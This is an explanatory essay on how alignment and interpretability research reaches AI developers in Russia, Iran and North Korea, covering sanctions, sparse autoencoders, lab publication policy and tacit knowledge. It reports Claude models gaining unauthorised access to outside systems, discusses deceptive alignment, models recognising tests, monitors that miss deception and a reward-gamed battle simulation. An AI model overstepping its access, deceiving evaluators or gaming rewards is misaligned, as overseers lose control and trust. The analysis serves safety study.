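# How alignment and interpretability research reaches developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea

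## The question and the developers it concerns

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model in order to explain or check its behaviour. Researchers in both fields publish much of their work openly, often with code, as do many of the people trying to make models more capable. Developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea build much of their AI on this openly published work from abroad, while sanctions, closed networks and travel limits separate them, to very different degrees, from the people who produced it.

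A team in Moscow, Tehran or Pyongyang that downloads a strong model, or follows a published recipe for training one, has a capable system. The question is whether it also has what it needs to notice dangerous behaviour in that system and correct it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, comes with whatever safety training its maker gave it, but downloading the model does not teach the team how to test or repair that training. The team can also remove the safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models can be strong; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. People elsewhere should care because, as the paper also notes, misuse and malfunctions in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world.

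### Safety methods and capability methods

The standard example of an alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model is trained to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to favour answers with high predicted preference.

One interpretability technique is the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of "features" from a large dictionary, and then to rebuild the original activity from those features. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of many features at once. Because only a few features are active at any moment, a person can often work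 out what one stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, researchers had applied the technique to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

"Safety methods" covers alignment and interpretability techniques and safety testing, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Capability methods make models stronger or cheaper to build. One example is the mixture-of-experts architecture, which divides parts of a network into many "experts" and runs only a few of them for each piece of text, so a very large model costs much less to run.

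The line between the two is unclear, and the answer depends on where one draws it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common usage, "Task Reliability", in which an AI is aligned if it "does that which we want it to do". Under that usage, alignment means getting better at carrying out tasks, and any bank that tunes a chatbot to follow instructions has already imported alignment research. Under a stricter usage, the developer must be able to catch a model whose good behaviour is misleading. Barez and colleagues hold that RLHF and red-teaming, which both work on a model's outward behaviour, are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim. A polite and obedient chatbot is therefore weak evidence that its makers could detect such a failure.

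### What has to travel

A team needs written knowledge, tools, computing power and trained people to apply and extend a body of research. These make up its research capacity, and each crosses borders by its own route.

Written knowledge spreads most easily, because a paper is a file that someone with an internet connection can copy for someone without one. Tools (code, datasets and open models) are nearly as easy to copy, but they usually sit on hosting services that can block users from particular countries, and they depend on other software that somebody has to keep up to date. Barez and colleagues released code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey, so a beginner who can get the files has worked examples as well as the theory.

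Computing power is different because it depends on physical goods that customs officers can stop or, failing that, on rented access to others' machines. Export controls bar Russia from advanced Western AI chips. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the resulting supply as a mix of Chinese chips and Western ones that developers bought before the controls or that smugglers brought in through third countries. A shortage of chips hurts both safety and capability work. It may hurt safety work more if developers put training first, though this is a guess about priorities, not a measured finding.

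Papers leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working beside experienced colleagues and that nobody has fully written down, such as a sense of which odd result deserves a week's attention. It spreads through jobs, doctoral places, visits and conferences, and these opportunities are unevenly distributed. The survey by Barez and colleagues comes from researchers at institutions in North America, Europe, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, including staff of Alibaba, Huawei and several Chinese universities, but no institution in Russia, Iran or North Korea appears in its list of contributors. These two lists are weak evidence, and they show where people work, not where they were born or studied. Still, a young researcher in Tehran who wanted to learn from any of these people in person would have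 to move or travel abroad.

### Available, used, used well

A public method may still be unavailable to a developer, unused, or used badly. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is available to a team in Moscow once the team can get the paper and the code. The team uses the method when it trains a sparse autoencoder on its own model, and uses it well only if it can tell a real finding from an artefact, which is hard even for specialists. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never switch on ("dead" features) and features that change when the same training starts from a different random seed. Someone who does not know about these faults could mistake an accident of training for a fact about the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that wrong or incomplete interpretations can produce misleading confidence that a model is safe. A team misled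 in this way might be worse off than one that never tried the method.

The available evidence varies in strength. If an Iranian paper cites a foreign safety method, the researchers who wrote it could presumably read about that method. A published safety test shows that somebody applied such a method. Showing competence requires stronger evidence, such as a result that other researchers can reproduce or a fault that the developer found and fixed.

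When a Russian company leaves a well-known method unused, isolation is one of several possible causes, and the company may be behaving as many unsanctioned companies do. Bengio and colleagues state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt good practice. They are referring to AI developers in general, most of whom face no sanctions.

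### Types of sanctions

The word "sanctions" is used for legal measures that work quite differently. The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list) has the broadest effect on those it names. *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, the page where the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes it, explains that the United States blocks the assets of listed people and organisations and generally prohibits US persons from dealing with them. The US Commerce Department's Entity List is narrower and requires a licence to export specified goods, software or technology to a listed organisation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, say that US companies can have some dealings with such an organisation but advise caution. The licence rule can also cover conversations, because releasing controlled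 technology or source code to a listed organisation's employee inside the United States may count as a "deemed export". UN sanctions, unlike the two US lists, bind all member states, and what they forbid depends on the resolution.

The UN measures on North Korea restrict scientific cooperation the most. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) requires all member states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people or groups that North Korea officially sponsors or that represent it, except for medical exchanges. Other cooperation can be exempted in two ways. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, the Council's sanctions committee must approve each activity. In all other fields, the cooperating state may itself determine that the activity will not contribute to the nuclear or missile programmes, but must notify the committee beforehand. The relevant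 paragraph does not mention AI, so a joint project on interpretability would seem to fall under the second procedure, if a government were willing to make that determination.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after a draft resolution to keep them terminated won only four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia (United Nations, *10,001st Meeting*). The restored measures include an arms embargo, bans on uranium enrichment and on work related to nuclear-capable missiles, asset freezes and travel bans on particular Iranians and companies, and limits on trade in goods with nuclear or missile uses (Nichols, *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*, 2025). Nichols mentions no general suspension of scientific cooperation like the one for North Korea. Enforcement is also in dispute, and Russia and China blocked further expert monitoring in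 September 2026 (AP, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

Russia holds a veto on the Security Council and faces no UN sanctions. The measures against it come from individual governments and the European Union, which do not always change them at the same time. When the Trump administration temporarily lifted US sanctions on Russian fuel in October 2026, Germany kept its own in place, according to Reuters' *Germany Sticks to Russia Sanctions After Trump Diesel Announcement* (2026). US policy on Iran has shifted too. In June, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported on a memorandum that would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Neither change was about AI, but any statement of what sanctions allow needs to specify a date and a country.

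### The developers

Four large companies lead AI development in Russia. Sber, a state-controlled savings bank that became a technology group, has GigaChat as its main model. Yandex, known for its search engine, makes YandexGPT and was the country's largest private technology company until its sale to government-approved investors. T-Bank, which changed hands in a similar way, makes T-Pro and T-Lite, and the telecoms group MTS makes Cotype. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that none of the four is a start-up and that all depend on state licences, contracts and goodwill. They also say the Russian models are built largely on foreign, mostly Chinese, work. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls projects like GigaChat niche products for the domestic market, especially the state sector. He attributes Russia's widening technological gap to the war in Ukraine,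 Western sanctions and the emigration of specialists.

Iran's developers are mainly universities, such as Sharif University of Technology and the University of Tehran, and state-backed projects. The country had a lively private technology sector in the 2010s, when, according to Kiselev, sanctions sheltered local counterparts of Amazon and Uber from foreign competition. Members of the elite then expropriated the successful firms, and many entrepreneurs gave up. Kiselev does not discuss AI laboratories in Iran, but this history may help explain why no Iranian company has a position like Sber's.

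For North Korea the record is older and patchier. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published in January 2024 by 38 North, a website specialising in the country, identifies two research centres. The Artificial Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2013 and is now part of the Ministry of Information Industry, and Kim Il Sung University set up a centre for advanced technology in 2014. One company advertises mobile phones that use neural networks to recognise faces, voices and fingerprints, and another sells surveillance cameras. Alignment may still be relevant to this work, although none of it is a large language model.

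In 2022 two North Korean researchers described a battle simulation that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The reward combined victory, the ratio of shells landed on the enemy to shells fired, and the share of the battle that the program's side survived. A program trained on such a score may learn to raise it in ways its designers did not intend, such as firing very rarely to protect its hit ratio. Alignment researchers have studied this problem at length, and it can occur without a powerful model. 38 North's discussion of the study covers sanctions and military use but does not mention the problem.

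Developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea are isolated in different ways, so an explanation that fits one group may not fit the others. Russian engineers can work with Chinese models and publish on foreign websites, but many of their colleagues have emigrated and they have lost most of their access to Western chips. Iranian academics belong to a university system with international ties, but work under sanctions whose scope keeps changing. North Korean developers work for the state behind a closed network, and most foreign scientists need clearance from their own governments to collaborate with them.

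### Three possible answers

The most optimistic view is that safety research spreads by itself, because it consists of papers and code that anyone can copy as easily as a training recipe. Others would say that using it properly depends on personal contact, which isolation cuts off. The main constraint may also be that the developers and their governments have little demand for these methods, rather than that they lack access to them.

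Few authors have asked the question in this form, so most of the evidence is indirect, but the possible answers have different implications. If papers and code were enough, Russian teams, which clearly follow foreign work on architectures, should follow foreign safety work about as closely. If contact matters, they should pick up the published tools but make mistakes that an experienced colleague would have caught, and these mistakes should be worst where people travel least. If demand is missing, lifting every sanction would change little. There may also be demand for something other than safety in the sense used here. Russia's law on large foundation models, in force since 1 September 2026, offers state support to developers whose models meet certain conditions, including conformity with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

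## The case that safety methods spread as easily as capability methods

The optimistic argument is that safety researchers publish most of their findings and release their code. They run many of their experiments on open-weight models, which outsiders can also download, and a good part of the work can be done on one powerful home computer. If all this is true, a team in Moscow or Tehran can adopt a safety method much as it adopts a new architecture, by reading the paper and running the code. US export rules generally don't restrict published research. Safety methods might even be easier to import than capability methods, because leading American laboratories publish a good deal about the safety of their models and much less about how they train them.

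### Interpretability with free models and tools

The best examples come from interpretability. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably the features of sparse autoencoders respond to the kinds of text they seem to represent. One of the three authors was at a secondary school, one had no institution and one was at Stanford University. For their largest tests they used Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders that Google had trained on its open-weight Gemma 2 models, so they did not have to pay for the expensive training. They also put their own code online for others to use.

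A group at Peking University has worked in the same way. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied three open-weight models, two from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Their method uses the model's parameters to identify which words switch a feature on and which words the feature then makes more likely. It needs no collection of texts and no second language model to write explanations. To check the results, they switched features off one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the word each feature seemed to promote. In 88 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, the score changed more than when they switched off a control feature of equal strength. They needed the models' weights for this work, but no help from Google or Meta.

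The large AI laboratories keep releasing free interpretability tools. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, released both its code and its trained models. Researchers in Russia have published studies that use the same free tools.

### How a sparse autoencoder works and what it costs

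A language model splits text into short pieces (tokens) and, at each of its layers, represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activation. Call one such list x. The autoencoder first turns x into a much longer list, h, with one entry for each feature:

h = ReLU(E·x + b)

E is a matrix, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. This is the encoder. After training, almost all the entries of h are zero for any given token, and the few others record which features are active and how strongly. The decoder then uses those few numbers to rebuild the original activation:

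x̂ = D·h + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, D is a second matrix and c is another list of constants. Each feature has its own column in D, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active features in proportion to their strength. Training adjusts both matrices to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

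The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second puts a price, λ, on using features at all.

A small example shows how the penalty works. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and there are two features, one for each direction. Using both, at strengths 2 and 1, rebuilds the activation perfectly and gives a penalty of 3λ. Leaving out the second feature cuts the penalty to 2λ but adds a squared error of 1, for a total of 1 + 2λ. Training minimises the total, so it keeps both features when λ is 0.1 (0.3 against 1.2) and drops the second when λ is 2 (6 against 5). Someone has to choose λ, and a bad choice gives either too many active features for anyone to interpret or a poor copy of the model's activity. One common variant avoids the penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

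The two matrices need little memory. Llama-3.1-8B has activations 4,096 numbers wide, and 65,536 is a reasonable number of features, so each matrix has 4,096 × 65,536 entries, or about 268 million. At 16 bits (two bytes) per entry, both together take up 1.07 gigabytes. The constants add only about 70,000 numbers.

| What has to fit in memory | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| The autoencoder at 16 bits | 537 million | 1.07 GB |
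| The autoencoder during training, at 16 bytes per parameter | 537 million | about 8.6 GB |
| An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 8 billion | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese open-weight model, at 8 bits | 671 billion | 671 GB |

A consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, can hold the 8-billion-parameter model and the finished autoencoder with almost 7 gigabytes to spare. Training the autoencoder takes more memory, because the usual procedure also stores a correction and two running averages for each of its parameters. The total is then slightly more than the card can hold. A team can avoid this problem by recording the activations first and then unloading the model; Dugan and colleagues also stored theirs in advance. Recording 100 million tokens would take about 820 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disc. By a rough count, the whole job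 takes 2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, or about eleven hours on a card that sustains 50 trillion a second.

The claim about hardware is right for small models, and one determined student could do this work. The strongest open models need far more hardware. Just storing DeepSeek-R1 would take 28 such cards. A company that already runs a model of that size has the machines to study it, but the cost is a greater obstacle for outsiders who might check the company's work, such as academics.

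Gemma Scope also fits only the models that Google trained it on. Most Russian developers build on Chinese models, so they would have to train autoencoders for those models themselves or find somebody who had. Further training also changes a model's activations, so when Dugan and colleagues adapted a Gemma model to a new task, they retrained the autoencoders to match it.

### What laboratories publish and what they hold back

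The stronger version of the argument depends on laboratories treating the two kinds of work differently, and there is some evidence that they do. In spring 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use today. Google researchers published the transformer architecture in 2017, and nearly all large language models still use it, so a similar rule at the time could have changed how AI developed in Russia and everywhere else.

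Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also guards its methods. It gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

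Anthropic also publishes a lot about safety. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes in more than 80 pages how the company monitors its models at work. In September the company described four unflattering incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

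*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a motive for this openness. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. A company with that aim wants its rivals to copy its safety practices. But Amodei also lists supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China among the things Anthropic has done for safety. Together, this suggests that Anthropic would like its safety methods to spread more widely than its models.

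But laboratories do not always publish safety findings freely. Three former DeepMind researchers said the company was reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini models look worse than others, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). A paper about a fault in a company's own model will often make that model look worse. A group of 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges because the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). Google (2026) has since said it will keep sharing research and tools, but its wording would still allow a six-month delay.

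Secrecy about capability can also hide evidence about safety. How fast AI is taking over AI research matters a great deal to competitors, and Anthropic's risk report treats it as a danger with its own threshold. When Anthropic cut evidence of that pace from METR's assessment, it withheld information about both capability and safety.

A bigger problem for the stronger claim, that safety methods spread more easily than capability methods, is that Chinese laboratories publish good training recipes. A developer in Moscow can use those instead of Google's. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model with a paper on the reinforcement learning used to improve its reasoning. Alibaba has released many versions of its Qwen models with technical reports. Russian companies already build on this work, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are only months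 behind the closed ones. American secrecy therefore delays outside developers somewhat, but it doesn't prevent them from building strong models. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, that published work of both kinds is within their reach.

### What the free tools can and cannot find

A team that downloads a safety tool also needs to know whether the tool works on its model. Sparse autoencoders are harder to judge than capability methods, which a team can usually check quickly by testing whether the model does better on a set of problems.

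Researchers cannot inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so they use language models. They show a model some texts that activate a feature and ask it for a short explanation. Then they test whether a model given only that explanation can tell where the feature is active, and treat its success rate as a measure of how interpretable the feature is.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A model with random parameters has learned nothing about language, so its features should score badly. They did score lower than the trained models' features in the smallest models, but in the largest the scores were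 similar.

This matters for anyone with little computing power. A student who tried the scores on a small model would have found that they worked, but would have been wrong to rely on them for a larger one. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. The random models' features tended to respond to only one or a few words, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words in the later layers. Heap and colleagues recommend always comparing results with those from a random model, which is easy for a team that has read the paper.

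A feature can be easy to interpret and still miss much of what it seems to detect. For example, a feature that responds to harmful requests is only useful as an alarm if it responds to nearly all of them, and looking at texts that did activate it can't show that. Tian and colleagues tested for this by asking a language model to write new texts like those that had activated a feature, then counting how many of the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know which texts were which found most of the missed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, so the misses were due to the features rather than the new texts.

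Those 82 features are only about 6 per cent of the total, and most features did well. But the sample had already lost its rarest and most fragile features, since only 2,061 of the 10,000 drawn were suitable for the test. Average reliability also fell as the autoencoders got wider, which is discouraging for a team that hopes a bigger dictionary will solve the problem. Although the autoencoders were free, the texts were written by GPT-4.1-mini, which OpenAI hosts and can refuse to serve to users in particular countries. Heap and colleagues used an open-weight Llama model instead, so relying on a hosted model is more a convenience than a necessity.

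Results on practical tasks are mixed. Autoencoders are usually compared with linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the raw activations and need no dictionary of features. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers built on autoencoder features did about as well as the probes, but no better. They see the main benefit as the ability to explain a decision rather than greater accuracy.

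Their own results look better than that. They wanted to recognise AI-written text, including text from sources unlike those in the training data. On one such test, a conventional detector scored 75 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, while a classifier built on the features of an ordinary Gemma model scored 92. With features taken from the conventional detector instead, the classifier scored about 76. The autoencoder had made that detector easier to read but had also reproduced its weaknesses. Spotting machine-written essays is much easier than spotting a model that hides its aims, so success with essays is only weak evidence that the method would detect such a model.

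An isolated team can learn all of this from published papers, which supports the optimistic view, because the warnings are as freely available as the tools. Whether a team that has read a warning can avoid the mistake depends partly on tacit knowledge.

### What stays inside the laboratory

Some of the most useful safety evidence comes from observing strong models at work, and outsiders see only a summary of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the scale of this evidence in its account of four incidents during tests of hacking ability. An evaluation partner's simulation was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and a later one found the fourth. The company then scanned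 about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged records. The company found no other case as serious.

Any developer can copy this two-stage design, and Sber or Yandex could apply it to their own models' records. But they could not easily reproduce the reviewing model or the collection of real failures that Anthropic now has for testing its monitors. Developers may learn more from Anthropic's mistakes than from its method, since a well-funded safety team with full access missed an incident on the first attempt.

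The strongest models may also be unavailable for study. Anthropic's August report covers "Model 2", an internal system the company had not released (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). If new kinds of misbehaviour appear first in the most capable models, researchers elsewhere cannot study them directly until open-weight models catch up.

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports gives the best picture of how far the methods have advanced. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version and other non-public material. It was concerned that alignment tests may be less informative if models can detect when they are being tested. The August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

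In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

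Readers of the fuller version saw material that is missing from the public one, including examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. A safety engineer in Moscow who studied the published report carefully would therefore still come away with too favourable a view of its methods. Even a perfect copy of Anthropic's approach would not give a developer good reason to be confident in a powerful model.

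If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, weaker models in Russia or Iran should be safe for the same reason, whatever their developers know about alignment. This reason will apply less as those models improve.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. On this view, better access would still help isolated developers follow the work, but it could not give them a reliable test, because nobody has one yet.

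### Methods that serve both purposes

The safety methods that have spread most successfully are also capability methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came out of alignment research, as a way to teach a model what people want when nobody can write it down as a rule. It also makes a better product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company that wanted only a useful chatbot would still have had good reason to adopt the method.

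A company can benefit from alignment research without being persuaded to adopt it, and perhaps without reading any. The chat versions of open-weight models have usually been trained on human or AI preferences before release, so a Russian bank that downloads one gets the results of that training but not the data. If the bank's engineers then train the model further on their own material, it may refuse fewer dangerous requests, and they may not notice unless they test for it.

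The values a model learns through this method depend on what the raters choose. The same code can teach a model to decline a request for a bomb recipe, write more cheerful sales copy or avoid criticising the government. Its use in Russia would therefore show that the technique had arrived, but only the raters' comparisons would show what developers were using it for.

Interpretability tools can also serve both purposes. Researchers steer a model by strengthening or suppressing its features. One developer could use a feature linked to harmful requests to block those requests, while another could use it to stop the model from refusing them. So far, though, these tools do much less than human feedback to make a product people will pay for. Tests for deceptive alignment do even less. A chatbot can sell well without them, so their spread depends on people who want them for their own sake.

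## The case that safety methods need personal contact

The argument for personal contact is that much of a safety researcher's skill is tacit knowledge, which papers and code may not convey. If so, even a developer in Tehran that wants to test its models for deception could download every published method and still use the harder ones badly.

The sociologist Harry Collins gathered some of the classic evidence in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found none that had made one work from published articles alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

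Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, and *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to machine learning. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know it, such as which parts of an earlier team's code they reused. Somatic knowledge comes from practice and lets an experienced engineer spot a bug from a training log. Collective knowledge consists of a research community's habits, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset, which no single paper explains. Li and colleagues consider relational knowledge the easiest to recover and collective knowledge the hardest.

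### Sharing safety devices for nuclear weapons

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used tacit knowledge to explain cooperation between rivals. A country benefits if its enemies' nuclear weapons don't go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands, so it has a reason to share devices that prevent this. Yet the United States has shared them with some rivals and not others. In Ding's theory, a government can share the idea for a simple device in a speech or a short briefing. Sharing a complex device also takes tacit knowledge, which scientists will share only if they trust each other, and that trust usually requires years of regular meetings.

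The simplest such devices were the early permissive action links (PALs), which were little more than combination locks that stopped anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Later PALs were much harder to separate from the weapon's design. Environmental sensing devices keep a warhead from arming until it has experienced the physical conditions of a real flight, such as the acceleration of a launch. A fire or a fall from a crane does not reproduce those conditions. Engineers have to match the device to a particular missile and warhead, so they can hardly explain it in full without describing the weapon.

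Ding compares four cases. In the first, from 1961 to 1963, the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs. The Kennedy administration was fitting them to American weapons in Europe and wanted the Soviets to do the same. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that sharing the idea was possible because both sides could see the benefit and early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

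The United States withheld PAL technology from China between 1990 and 1999. American PALs were more complex by then, and the two countries' weapons scientists hardly knew each other at the start of the decade. Their laboratories began an exchange in 1994 on matters such as protecting nuclear material, but it ended in 1999 amid accusations in Congress that China had stolen American warhead designs.

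Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 made their security an urgent concern in Washington. The United States helped with ordinary protection, such as fences and detection equipment, but up to 2003, when Ding's case ends, it did not share PALs. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to American officials' fear that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could increase the overall risk. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

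American cooperation with Russia, from 1994 to 2007, went much further. American and Soviet scientists had already measured each other's underground nuclear tests in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories set up a formal exchange on the safety and security of warheads, and their staff worked side by side on storing and monitoring nuclear material. Ding concludes that regular contact made it possible to share complex safety knowledge.

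The four cases fit the theory, but they also differed in ways that have little to do with tacit knowledge. Russia in the 1990s was short of money and on fairly good terms with Washington, while China faced accusations of spying. The fear about Pakistan's readiness would have applied to a device of any complexity. RAND also concludes that prior engagement helped in the Soviet case and that its absence hurt in the cases of China and Pakistan, but this conclusion is not independent support because it draws on the same history.

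Nuclear engineers needed trust because their knowledge of warheads was secret, but most alignment research is public, and a reader in Moscow can download it without anyone's trust. In Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), Ding emphasizes trust when discussing AI. Ding recommends that the United States and China build channels between their scientists now, so that these exist if more powerful AI creates a brief opportunity to work together on safety. This advice concerns cooperation between states, not whether people can learn published safety methods without a teacher. The nuclear cases offer only an analogy on that question.

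### Which safety skills a paper can carry

No published study seems to have ranked safety work by how much experience it takes, so any ranking is an inference from how the methods work. Running a published tool would rank among the tasks needing least experience. So would applying a well-documented training method, because the code contains most of the steps and the team can see whether the chatbot has improved.

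Some mathematical work on alignment may be no harder to do alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a public collection of open problems and points them to an online atlas of relevant computer-checked proofs. The atlas also gives verdicts on submitted solutions. A mathematician in Tehran or St Petersburg could therefore find out whether a proof is right without knowing anyone in the field, although choosing a problem that matters for real systems would still take judgement.

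It is hard to judge whether an evaluation measured what it claims to measure. Suppose a team puts a model through 1,000 situations in which it could deceive its user, and a second model reads the transcripts and flags no deception. The first model may be honest, it may have recognised the test, or the second model may be bad at detecting deception. If the first model deceived the user ten times and the second catches only one such case in five, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The program reports zero deceptions in every case. An experienced evaluator would add known examples of deception to the transcripts to see how many the second model catches, but a beginner might not think of this.

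Investigating a model that may be hiding its aims probably takes the most experience. The investigators have no known answer to check their findings against, the model's explanations may mislead them, and they must decide which odd results to pursue and when to stop. But even the leading laboratories have no settled method for this, so an isolated team loses less by going without their advice than it would in a mature field.

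How alignment researchers train gives some support to the argument for contact. *Math for AI safety* directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair them with a mentor for a first research project, and adds that many institutes run long fellowships or visitor programmes. According to *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), MATS has supported several hundred people since 2021. The paper calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for alignment work and says that few organisations outside a handful of laboratories and academic groups can do difficult alignment and evaluation work quickly. It assumes this rather than measuring it. *Expert Survey* (2025) is more cautious and suggests that a shortage of specialists may be one cause of underinvestment in research on AI reliability and security, and that researchers' lack of access to advanced models may be another.

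None of this proves that beginners need mentors. Fellowship programmes choose promising applicants, some of whom would have done well anyway. A real test would compare people with and without mentors on the same task. Mentoring can also be remote, as it is at SPAR, so a student in Russia with a good internet connection could in principle get the same advice as one in Canada, if the programme could legally accept both.

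Experienced people are scarce and live mostly in a few places. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who averaged only 4.4 years in the field. About 91 per cent were in North America or Europe. This exaggerates the concentration, because the team recruited mainly among people who had attended one international conference, and so would have missed many who could not travel. When asked about obstacles to research with human participants, respondents mainly cited time, funding and finding participants, although many also reported tensions with mentors and institutions.

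### The objection that code contains the know-how

The main objection to the nuclear analogy is that software carries far more know-how than a warhead drawing does. Someone with a drawing still has to find the materials, machine the parts and learn from failures, whereas code performs the steps itself. Anyone can run it, change one line and run it again. Code also records choices that the accompanying paper never mentions, so a good library lets a beginner use an expert's decisions without understanding them.

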